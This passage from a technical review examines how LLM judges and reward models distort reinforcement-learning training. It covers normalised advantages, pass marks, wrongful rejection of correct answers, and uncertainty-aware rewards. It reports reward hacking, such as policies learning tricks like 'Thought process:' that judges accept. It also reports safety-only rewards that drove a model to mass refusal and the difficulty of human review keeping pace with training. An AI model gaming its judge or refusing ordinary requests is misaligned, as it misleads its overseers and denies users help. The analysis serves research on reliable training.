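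*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that a normalised advantage never falls below −(K − 1)/√K in a group of K outputs. For eight outputs this limit is −2.47, or −2.65 with the population form of the standard deviation used here. The maximum penalty is therefore the same for an output that loses one point for a clumsy closing sentence and one that loses eight points for an invented dosage.

Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, as *Olmo 3* does. The table compares the two versions.

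| Scores in the group | Answer | Advantage | Without dividing by s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven 8s and a 7 | The 7 | −2.65 | −0.875 |
| Seven 8s and a 0 | The 0 | −2.65 | −7 |
| Six 8s, a 7 and a 0 | The 7 | +0.05 | +0.125 |
| Six 8s, a 7 and a 0 | The 0 | −2.63 | −6.875 |
| Eight 8s | Any | 0 | 0 |

Without the division, the penalty for the 7 is an eighth of the penalty for the 0, in line with the scores. In the third row, one very bad answer lowers the mean enough that training slightly reinforces the 7, with or without the division.

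Even without the division, the one-point gap may not reflect a real difference in quality. If the judge had given the eighth answer an 8, as it might on a second reading, the group would have tied and produced no update. Such gaps can be common. Suppose all eight answers deserve the same score, and the judge gives each an 8 with probability 7/8 and a 7 otherwise. About 39% of groups will then contain exactly one 7, and 34% will contain none.

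Chance decides which answer gets the 7, so these penalties tend to cancel out over many groups. Such random errors mostly delay learning. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) tries to reduce these errors by scoring each output twice and weakening the update when the scores look unreliable.

The penalties don't cancel if the judge takes off the point for a consistent reason. Suppose the judge always gives 7 to an explanation that admits the evidence is mixed. Whenever one such answer appears among seven confident ones, it gets the full −2.65 penalty. The policy soon stops admitting doubt, even though the developers may have meant the point as a small deduction.

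*Pref-GRPO* (2025) found this amplification in image generator training. When a reward model gave nearly identical scores to all the images in a group, normalisation turned the tiny differences into large advantages, which the paper calls "illusory", and the generators began to exploit the reward model. The same arithmetic applies to text, but the experiments were on images.

### Pass marks

A pass mark removes the difference between answers that score 0.80 and 0.81, since both pass, but it turns scores of 0.49 and 0.51 into 0 and 1. Dropping the standard deviation no longer helps, because the software receives only the 0 and 1, not how close the failing answer came to passing.

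Errors are most common near the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and the judge's scores vary around the right value with a standard deviation of 0.1. An answer that deserves 0.80 will almost never fail, but one that deserves 0.55 will fail 31% of the time and then get the same reward as a worthless answer. Training also doesn't reward the policy for improving an answer that already passes safely.

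Wahi's contract-review system shows what a pass mark can do to correct work. Agents had to quote the part of a contract that broke a rule, and a program compared the quotation with one chosen by a human reviewer:

overlap = words in both quotations / words in either quotation

A quotation passed if the overlap was at least 0.50. Suppose the reviewer marked a 60-word passage and the agent quoted only the 28 words that mattered. The overlap is 28/60, or 0.47, and the agent fails. An agent that copies the whole passage plus 50 irrelevant words scores 60/110, or 0.55, and passes. Wahi reports that agents failed this way when they skipped standard wording or shortened a long provision with an ellipsis, even though human reviewers often make the same cuts and judged the quotations correct.

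The overlap rule was a simple program, but the language-model judges in the same system made similar mistakes. In one case, the agent and the human reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement, the agent because the contractor couldn't control revenue and the reviewer because the target didn't belong in that type of contract. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase. In another case, an agent flagged an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal, and the judge failed it for missing a stray semicolon in the same clause. With partial credit, the score could have reflected that the agent found the serious problem.

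Maximising such a pass rate pushes an optimiser towards long quotations, much as Wahi's optimiser came to favor the judge's keywords.

### Right answers to the hardest problems

A judge can reject correct answers far more often on hard problems than on easy ones. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check each other's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, without seeing the correct answers. They divided the problems into quarters by how often the models solved them. To study wrongful rejections, they sampled 5,000 correct answers that GPT-4o had checked from each quarter. According to Gupta and Joshi, the verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest.

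The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. If a verifier got a hard problem wrong, it rejected the right answer because it didn't match the verifier's own. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained this kind of mistake. The judge doesn't appear uncertain in these borderline cases because it has worked out an answer and treats it as correct.

A judge that has settled on a wrong answer can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options, A is correct, and the judge has settled on B. It rejects every answer of A and accepts every answer of B. If wrong answers are split evenly between B and C, it accepts none of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. The factor J, which sets the direction of training, is then 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Zhou and colleagues found worse-than-chance accuracy on hard verbal reasoning problems and explain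 it this way. The theory of J predicts that using those verdicts as rewards would make wrong answers more likely, but nobody has tested this on these problems.

For open-ended problems the damage is milder. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at every level of difficulty. If it rejects 0.6% of right answers, J is 0.79. If it rejects 49.0% of them, J is 0.31, so training still moves in the right direction but with a much weaker signal. Suppose also that only one of the policy's eight answers to a hard prompt is right. At the 49.0% rejection rate, the judge will reject the right answer and accept at least one wrong one in 39% of such groups, so the update favors a wrong answer over the right one. In another 10%, it will reject all eight and the group gives no training signal.

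The policy can learn the most from these prompts. It gains little from another reward on a problem it already solves seven times in eight, but a rare success on a hard problem may contain a method that it seldom uses. A judge that rejects half of these successes slows the policy's learning where it has the most room to improve.

A stronger judge helped less than one might expect. Verifiers that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers to problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where chance is 50%. Two models that reason at length before deciding, and one with 235 billion parameters, also recognized right answers less often when the problems were hard.

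Today's strongest models would solve many problems that GPT-4o couldn't, and would presumably reject fewer right answers to them. But developers tend to train on problems that the current policy seldom solves, and a judge of similar ability will often fail to solve those too. A judge that can see a reference answer has much less need to solve the problem, so the 49.0% figure shouldn't apply there.

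Zhou and colleagues measured these rates on fixed answers, so the effect on training is inferred. The nearest training evidence comes from rule-based checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, which found that 38.5% were correct, mostly with unexpected notation, formatting or language. Repairing such rejections during training raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Whether a correct answer was wrongly rejected depended more on how it looked than on how hard the problem was.

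Judges seem more likely to accept bad work than to reject good work. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* finds that models are more reliable at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones, and that they often miss a small error in a nearly correct solution. A hard verdict can therefore help a borderline answer as well as hurt it.

### Safer formats, vaguer claims and refusals

A policy can respond to a penalty by doing better work or by avoiding whatever triggers it. Some avoidance is harmless. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to put the final answer inside a formatting command because a mathematics checker looked for it there. The policy that switched to Chinese after a checker rejected English answers changed its behavior more, but its arithmetic still improved.

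Avoidance does more harm when the safest answer is also the least useful. Suppose a judge gives 1 for the right dose and 0 for a wrong one, and a policy names the right dose 70% of the time. If the judge also gives 1 to "your doctor will choose a dose that suits you" 80% of the time, the vague sentence gets a higher average reward, so training favors it. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, and it is unclear how often real training produces such hedging.

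The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives direct evidence about refusals from training a 4-billion-parameter chat model with a reward based only on a safety classifier. The model became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely large share of requests. Its scores on mathematics, coding and science tests hardly changed, so a developer who watched only those tests would have missed the problem. With a second reward that also penalised excessive refusal, safety rose from about 60 to over 97 on a separate classifier's scale without the extreme refusal rate.

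If a reward measures only safety, refusing a delicate question earns a higher average reward than answering it carefully, because a refusal always passes and a careful answer has some chance, however small, of failing. Safety classifiers may add to the effect if they treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, a weakness that *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) calls the "refusal-cue shortcut".

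OpenAI has moved away from a comply-or-refuse target. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that its earlier models learned either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The paper compares two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. The hard boundary led OpenAI's o3 to answer the neutrally worded request in full, with too much detail, and to flatly refuse the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

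The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the response instead of the request:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A minor violation gets an intermediate safety score, and a severe one gets 0. A refusal can get some credit for helpfulness if it includes an explanation and alternatives.

The formula makes two changes at once by rewarding helpfulness and grading safety. The table separates these changes, using invented scores for five replies to a request that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. In the pass-or-fail columns, a reply with any violation fails.

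| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Pass-or-fail safety alone | Helpfulness × pass-or-fail safety | Helpfulness × graded safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous detail | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General guidance with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

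Rewarding helpfulness is enough to discourage bare refusals. Grading safety changes only the second row, but that change can affect what the policy learns. Suppose the policy tries to give general guidance and includes one detail too many half the time. With pass-or-fail safety, its attempts earn an average of (0.6 + 0) / 2, or 0.30, which is less than the 0.40 for refusing with alternatives. With graded safety, they earn (0.6 + 0.56) / 2, or 0.58, which is more than refusing earns. A hard cut-off thus pushes the policy away from borderline answers, even when a refusal earns less than a good answer.

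Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. They compared the versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each prompt. The version trained with the new method was safer on requests that could have a harmless purpose and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its remaining violations were less severe, and its safe responses were substantially more helpful.

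The new method also used different training examples, which showed the model three ways to respond instead of two, and added the helpfulness score to the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading. The Qwen experiment doesn't isolate it either, because it changed the reward by penalising refusals. These experiments support the conclusions that rewarding safety alone can cause mass refusal and that rewarding help within safety limits can reduce it. We only infer from arithmetic like the example above that graded scores reduce refusals by themselves. To measure that effect, a developer would have to train two policies with the same judge and helpfulness score, and round the safety score to pass or fail for only one of them.

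*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) argues that a safe-or-unsafe label is too crude for requests with more than one possible purpose. It tests whether a model adjusts how much help it gives by comparing the model's responses to harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of roughly the same task.

An intermediate safety score still has only one meaning, which in OpenAI's scheme is a minor violation for a score of 0.7. If half the reviewers saw a serious violation and the other half saw none, a single score near the middle would hide their disagreement, and the training software would treat the response as mildly unsafe.

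## Can the judge's uncertainty be built into the reward?

If a judge reported its uncertainty along with its score, the training software could distinguish a middling score that reflects disagreement from one that reflects a mild fault, and give the uncertain score less weight. Researchers have tried several versions of this idea, which differ in how they estimate and use the uncertainty.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

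The least compute-intensive way to estimate a judge's uncertainty is to use its own probabilities. Just before a judge writes a score from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability to each digit, perhaps 60% to "4", 30% to "5" and 10% to "3". These probabilities are less informative if the judge reasons first, because its reasoning has usually settled on a score by then. The probability of that score may be close to 100% even if a second attempt would have reached a different one. Running the judge several times and measuring the spread of its scores captures that variation, but takes several times as much compute.

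Neither method can reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time, but disagreement between different judges can reveal it if some of them don't share the mistake. Another approach measures how far an answer is from a reward model's training examples. This requires access to the model's internals and training data, so it suits a reward model that developers trained themselves better than a commercial model they only prompt.

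A judge's uncertainty can come from its own ignorance, which statisticians call *epistemic* uncertainty, or from the ambiguity of a contested case, which they call *aleatoric* uncertainty. Token probabilities and repeated runs measure a mix of the two. Distance from the training data is meant to measure only epistemic uncertainty, which a stronger judge may be able to reduce.

### Using the expected score

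The simplest change is to replace the judge's most likely score with its average:

expected score = sum of (each possible score × its probability)

The probabilities above give an expected score of 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3, or 4.2. Suppose that for another answer the judge gives 50% to "4", 30% to "3" and 20% to "2". The most likely score is again 4, but the expected score is 3.3.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to make judges more consistent. The judge scores answers on a 100-point scale, and software converts the average back to a five-point scale. When comparing two answers directly, the judge sees them in both orders, and the software adds up each verdict's probabilities across the two orders. The team tested the method on answers to 580 questions from two chatbot benchmarks.

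When Llama-3.1-70B was the judge, its scores conflicted with its own direct comparisons for 23.32% of pairs under ordinary scoring and 14.89% under TrustJudge. Its comparisons also contradicted each other within some groups of five answers, such as by preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C. TrustJudge reduced the share of groups with a contradiction from 15.22% to 4.40%.

Accuracy improved much less, with the judge's comparisons matching the reference labels 81.6% of the time, up from 80.4%. Part of the gain in consistency comes from fewer ties, since two answers with the same score count as a conflict whenever the judge prefers one of them. G-Eval, an older method that also weights scores by their probabilities, had already reduced the conflicts to 15.77%, so most of the reduction comes from the weighting and not from TrustJudge's refinements.

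In GRPO, expected scores could help by separating many of the tied answers that Landesberg found, but they would also create tiny gaps that dividing by the standard deviation can turn into full-sized penalties. Wang and colleagues recommend treating very small differences as ties, which would help here too.

The expected score also doesn't show how uncertain the judge was. A judge split evenly between 1 and 5 produces the same 3.0 as a judge that is certain of 3, so the training software needs a separate measure of uncertainty to treat the two cases differently.

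### Penalising disagreement

With several judges, the second number can be the spread of their scores:

reward = mean score − k × standard deviation

Suppose five judges score two answers. All five give the first answer 0.7, while three give the second 1.0 and two give it 0.5. The second answer has the higher mean, 0.8, but its standard deviation is 0.245. Subtracting one standard deviation (k = 1) leaves it a reward of 0.555, compared with 0.7 for the first, so training favors the answer that the judges agree on. A stricter rule uses the lowest score as the reward, which gives the first answer 0.7 and the second 0.5.

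Researchers first tested such rules on language models with *ensembles*, groups of reward models trained on the same human or simulated preferences. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 experiments using five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, they also reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

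When the software picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the lowest-score rule and a penalty on variance both prevented over-optimisation, but a plain average did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

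Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, which used preferences from real people. They trained a language model from scratch five times with different random seeds, then turned each copy into five reward models. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Their scores differed much more on the outputs of a policy trained against one of them, especially when the reward models came from different copies.

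Ensembles built from different copies worked best. When used to choose among candidate summaries, they produced picks that beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles built from one copy and 85.3% for single reward models. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average score usually made little difference.

The policy still picked up some habits because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

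Eisenstein and colleagues explain why disagreement within an ensemble failed as a warning. The members' scores tend to differ on cases close to the line between good and bad. But a policy can move far from that line, into text unlike anything in the training data, where all the members may make the same error.

### What newer work adds to ensembles

Some later work estimates uncertainty with less memory and computation than an ensemble needs. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate it from a single trained reward model. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) also describes Bayesian reward models, which learn a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set.

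*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training on the average score of an ensemble whose members come independently from the same training process. As the ensemble grows, the result approaches that of training on the average of infinitely many such members, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members. If that infinite average equals the true reward, the policy approaches the quality of one trained on the true reward. Adding members does not remove a bias they all share, so in that case the policy converges on the biased goal.

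The same paper shows why a shared error can do so much damage. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. Suppose every judge overrates one kind of answer by 0.3. With λ = 0.1, that error multiplies the probability of such answers, relative to correctly scored ones, by e³, or about 20. With λ = 0.05, the factor is e⁶, or about 400. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run experiments on ensembles.

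### Giving uncertain cases less weight

A penalty lowers the score of an answer the judges are unsure about, so training can end up discouraging a good answer. Another option is to make a smaller update for such answers. The simplest version ignores them altogether. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, lists this method alongside penalties.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a sliding scale. Their reward model predicts a range for each score, and they adjust the ranges until about 90% of the ratings in a separate set of examples fall inside. A wide range means high uncertainty. The software converts its width into a noise variance Nᵢ for answer i, and calculates

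advantage = [S / (S + Nᵢ)] × (score − group mean) / √S

Here S is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance, and a tiny constant keeps it above zero. The first factor is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for an unreliable one.

This deals well with the one-point gaps that ordinary GRPO exaggerates. Suppose seven answers score 8, one scores 7, and every score has a noise variance of 0.25. The scores have a variance of 0.11, which is less than the noise variance, so S and the advantages are almost zero. If the eighth answer scores 0 instead, the variance is 7, S is 6.75, and that answer's advantage is −2.60. Ordinary GRPO gives the eighth answer an advantage of −2.65 in both cases.

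The formula works less well when one uncertain score distorts the group. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a reward model gives 20 to a padded, repetitive answer and 8 to a concise answer that follows the instructions. The group's mean is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the padded answer an advantage of +1.66 and the concise answer −0.15. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 4 for the others. The padded answer's advantage then falls to about +0.38, but the concise answer's also falls, to −0.20. The weight can shrink an advantage but never change its sign, and the group mean still includes the unreliable 20.

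The paper's abstract says the method reduces reward hacking, but the experiments only measure how well the reward model predicts ratings on fixed data. On one dataset, the reward model explained 79% of the variation in ratings for the half of the answers it was most certain about, compared with 56% for an ordinary reward model on a randomly chosen half. The paper warns that the ranges may become unreliable if the policy's outputs drift far from the data used to set them.

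*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) tested a similar idea in reinforcement learning and reported 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. The tests used simple grid worlds, so they provide little evidence about how the idea would work for a policy that can choose among billions of texts.

### Correcting for known error rates

The methods so far estimate uncertainty separately for each answer. If developers know only how often a judge errs overall, they can still correct its rewards on average. For a judge that answers 1 or 0, the correction is

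corrected reward = (verdict − FPR) / J

where FPR is the false-positive rate and J is 1 minus both error rates. For the language-model verifier that Cai and colleagues measured, with an FPR of 0.336 and a J of about 0.50, an acceptance becomes +1.32 and a rejection −0.67. Averaged over the judge's errors, a right answer now earns exactly 1 and a wrong answer exactly 0.

GRPO subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any change of scale, so the software has to apply this correction after that step. *Noise-corrected GRPO* does so with error rates estimated from labelled examples. With real reward models, the correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

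Gupta and Joshi describe a second correction, from Cai and colleagues, that needs only the false-negative rate. Developers can estimate that rate during training by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Both corrections assume that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. When the reference answers contained mistakes that the policy itself tended to make, the second correction failed even with the true error rates. Neither correction has been tested on false positives that the policy could learn to trigger. The formula for the first suggests that it would not help, because it gives every accepted answer the same reward, whether the answer is a sound solution or a trick. Dividing by J also amplifies noise. If a trick spread and J fell to 0.05, a correction that used the current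 error rate would multiply the rewards by 20, and one that used an outdated rate would be wrong.

### Asking a stronger judge about uncertain cases

Uncertainty can also determine which judge is used. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combine a fast reward model with a slower, more accurate judge, DeepSeek-R1. The reward model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 6,766 pairs of answers labelled with people's preferences. Given two answers to a prompt, it estimates how much better the first one is.

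Measuring disagreement between reward models on pairs of answers avoids a problem with using single scores. One model may score two answers 3 and 2, while another scores them 8 and 7. Both rate the first answer one point higher. Preference data can't determine which overall level is right, so the gap between levels doesn't measure uncertainty.

To estimate uncertainty, Xu and colleagues replace the reward model's last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose predictions become less certain further from the training examples. The resulting number u is close to 1 for pairs like those in the training data and higher for unfamiliar ones. The reward model then handles each pair as follows:

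1. It calculates a raw difference in quality, g, and the uncertainty u.
2. If u is below a chosen threshold, the software uses g/u as the difference.
3. If u is above the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides whether the first answer is better, worse or tied. The software converts the verdict into a large positive difference, a large negative one or zero.
4. An answer's advantage is its average difference from the other answers to the same prompt.

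The threshold depends only on u, because u measures the reward model's epistemic uncertainty. A pair's g can be near zero because the two answers are about equally good, in which case a stronger judge would add little.

To test whether the uncertainty estimate helped, the team compared this method with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy on two preference-judgment benchmarks.

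| Benchmark | Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

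The number of calls slightly understates the method's running time, because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs. Choosing pairs by uncertainty was still more accurate than choosing them at random for the same running time. On RewardBench, it reached 90.6% accuracy in about 540 seconds, compared with 89.1% for random pairs.

The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 prompts, with four answers to each. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the benchmarks below, use a language model to compare the policy's answers with another model's. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

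| Training signal | Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| Reward model only | None | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| Chosen by uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| Chosen by uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| Chosen at random | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Chosen at random | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% |

Sending pairs to DeepSeek-R1 based on uncertainty worked better than sending them at random, but the gains over the reward model alone were under two points. Differences of this size may be partly chance, because the run with 6.4% random calls scored 1.6 points lower on Arena-Hard than the run with no calls, and random calls to a better judge should not make a policy worse. The team did not train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so it is unclear how much of the possible improvement the method captured.

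The method also treats the stronger judge as an oracle. Suppose the reward model scores an answer 0.4 and 0.2 above two others, and DeepSeek-R1 judges it worse than a third. If the software treats that verdict as 95% certain, it sets that difference to −2.94, and the answer's advantage is (0.4 + 0.2 − 2.94) / 3, or −0.78. That one verdict outweighs both of the reward model's estimates, even if the stronger judge was unsure. A human reviewer could judge the most uncertain pairs instead, which Xu and colleagues mention but did not test.

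### Which methods have been tested in training?

Only some of these methods have been tested on a policy that was changing in response to the reward. *TrustJudge* used the judge's scores to build a fixed set of better and worse answers, then trained models to prefer the better ones. Because the set was fixed, those models could not search for the judge's mistakes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for atypical answers from the score, but tests this penalty by selecting among answers from an unchanged model.

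| Method | Study | Test with a language model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | Wang and colleagues | Training on fixed pairs | Win rate 3.2 to 3.7 points higher |
| Penalty for disagreement | Coste and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Less over-optimisation |
| Ensemble average or median | Eisenstein and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Better outputs, but shared exploits remained |
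| Penalty for atypical answers | *From Curiosity to Caution* | Selection among answers | No policy trained |
| Smaller weights | Pan and colleagues | Prediction on fixed data | No policy trained |
| Correction for error rates | *Noise-corrected GRPO* | Reinforcement learning | Up to 6.7 points higher accuracy |
| Stronger judge for uncertain pairs | Xu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Up to 1.7 points higher win rate |

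### Confident errors

All of these methods except the correction for error rates depend on the judge being less certain when it is wrong. The errors that do the most damage in training may be the ones the judge makes confidently. Suppose five judges each estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and they do this for two answers. The first is correct but uses an unusual method, and the judges give it 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7. The second is an empty trick, and they give it 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.97.

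| Rule | Correct but unusual answer | Trick |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Lowest score | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Averaging the judges' scores leaves the trick 0.25 ahead of the honest answer, and adding more judges with the same weakness would not change that. The disagreement penalty widens the gap to 0.38, because the judges' scores differ only on the honest answer. Giving uncertain cases less weight would also weaken the training signal for the honest answer more than for the trick. A system that uses a stronger judge when the first judges' scores differ would send it the honest answer and accept the trick without further review.

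The Google experiment was a real case of this kind, since all the reward models agreed that list-shaped answers were better. Prompted judges have behaved similarly. Majority votes did not reliably stop them from accepting "Thought process:" as an answer, and GPT-4o often rejected correct solutions because it had worked out a wrong answer of its own. A gap in the rubric is even harder to detect, because the judge can be rightly certain that an answer meets every listed criterion.

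Uncertainty methods work best on errors that already do fairly little harm to training, such as a trick that the judge accepts only half the time. Reducing these errors is useful because it saves training time and keeps borderline answers from being penalized too heavily, but it doesn't remove the errors most likely to cause a collapse.

Distance from the training data is a more promising measure of uncertainty because it doesn't depend on judges disagreeing. A lone colon is unlike any normal answer, so a distance measure could flag it even if every judge accepts it. Eisenstein and colleagues recommended research in this direction. Xu and colleagues used an uncertainty estimate of this type, but did not test it on a known exploit. A distance measure would probably miss self-praise or a confident tone, because both are common in ordinary text. It could also flag an original solution, and penalizing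 such solutions would discourage the policy from finding new methods.

If the reward includes the judge's uncertainty, training optimises the uncertainty estimate too. When unfamiliar text loses points, a policy can increase its reward by solving the problem better or by writing in a style more familiar to the judge, and the second may be easier to learn.

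## When should a case go to a human, and can review keep pace with training?

In *selective judging*, a judge that can estimate its own uncertainty decides the cases it is confident about and abstains on the rest. Those cases can then go to a stronger checker or a person, which is known as *escalation*. The hard part is deciding how confident the judge has to be to give a verdict.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set that threshold with a statistical guarantee. Their model judges picked the better of two answers, and people labeled a sample of about 500 cases. The researchers started with a very strict threshold and loosened it step by step for as long as the labels supported the claim that accepted verdicts would match people's choices at least a set percentage of the time, such as 85%. When a cheap model wasn't confident enough, the case went to a stronger one, and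 the last model could abstain.

With a target of 85% agreement with people, the system decided 63.2% of a set of chatbot comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to decide every case. When GPT-4's threshold was set from the observed error rate alone, it met the target in 54.4% of splits, because a judge can look better on a small sample than it is.

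### Judge, retrieve or abstain

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply the idea to factual questions and give an unsure judge a second attempt with evidence from the web:

1. The judge reads a question and an answer, without a reference answer, and replies true or false. Software calculates its uncertainty from the probabilities behind that reply.
2. If the uncertainty is below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict.
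3. If not, the system searches the web for the question and shows the judge the top three results, and the judge decides again.
4. If the new uncertainty is below a second threshold, the system accepts the new verdict.
5. Otherwise the judge abstains and the system flags the case for human review.

To set the thresholds, the team ran both attempts on about 1,000 questions with known answers. For each pair of thresholds, they counted the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then used the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. At 95% confidence, 5 errors in 100 accepted verdicts give a limit of 10.2%, which narrowly fails a 10% target, while 50 errors in 1,000 give a limit of 6.3%, which passes. The system uses the passing pair that accepts the most verdicts.

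The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Searching many pairs on the same data favors pairs that do well by chance, so the team also reports a stricter version that corrects for the search. In tests with four judges, two answering models and four sets of questions, the average error rate stayed at or below the target.

With a 20% error target, an 8-billion-parameter judge could decide 7% of one set of questions from memory and 82% on a second attempt with web evidence. On two other sets, the same judge left far more cases undecided when the target was stricter.

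| Errors allowed among accepted verdicts | Trivia questions left undecided | Multi-step questions left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | Nearly all |
| 10% | 37% | 96% |
| 15% | 9% | 51% |
| 20% | None | 26% |
| 25% | None | 4% |

No person reviewed the undecided cases. Badshah and colleagues simply left them out of the evaluation.

### Why the guarantee weakens in training

Both methods assume that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. In training, the policy writes the new cases, and every update changes the policy. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but contains a trick that makes the judge confidently approve it. The trick barely affects the error rate in the labelled sample, so the threshold passes. If training then spreads the trick to 40% of answers, at least 40% of accepted verdicts will be wrong, even though the judge and the threshold are the same.

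*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) calls this problem *feedback covariate shift*, because past results shape the policy, which then determines the next data. Some guarantees survive milder changes. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, and the system still met its target more than 90% of the time. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, when many of the results had changed, and errors stayed below the target. Neither test used answering models that had been trained against the judge.

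The thresholds did fail under other shifts. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), thresholds carried over from one dataset to another missed their error target in 14 of 16 transfers. A monitor that kept receiving the correct result for every case, including those it had withheld, met the target in all 16. This supports continued checking, but the monitor needed far more labels than human reviewers could supply during training.

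Another option is to limit how far training can move the policy from a trusted older one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) caps how much more likely the new policy can make any action than the older policy does. If the older policy used a trick once in 10,000 answers and the cap is a factor of ten, the new policy can use it at most once in 1,000. The same cap applies to rare but excellent solutions, so it also limits what the policy can learn. The method needs recalibrating if the mix of prompts changes.

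Even where a guarantee holds, it limits only the average error. A 10% target allows one accepted verdict in ten to be wrong, and those errors could all come from one trick that the policy can learn.

### A budget for 76,800 verdicts

Recalibration and escalation both need people, but training produces verdicts quickly. A run of 300 steps with 256 outputs per step, the size Lyu and colleagues used, needs 76,800 verdicts. Sending 1% of them to people means 768 reviews, or 64 hours at five minutes each.

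Training can take much less time than that. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), two runs that trained a very small policy against a judge took 84 and 88 minutes on eight graphics processors. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) took about 22 hours to train a 4-billion-parameter policy. The table shows how many people, working without a break, would be needed to review a share of 76,800 verdicts in those times.

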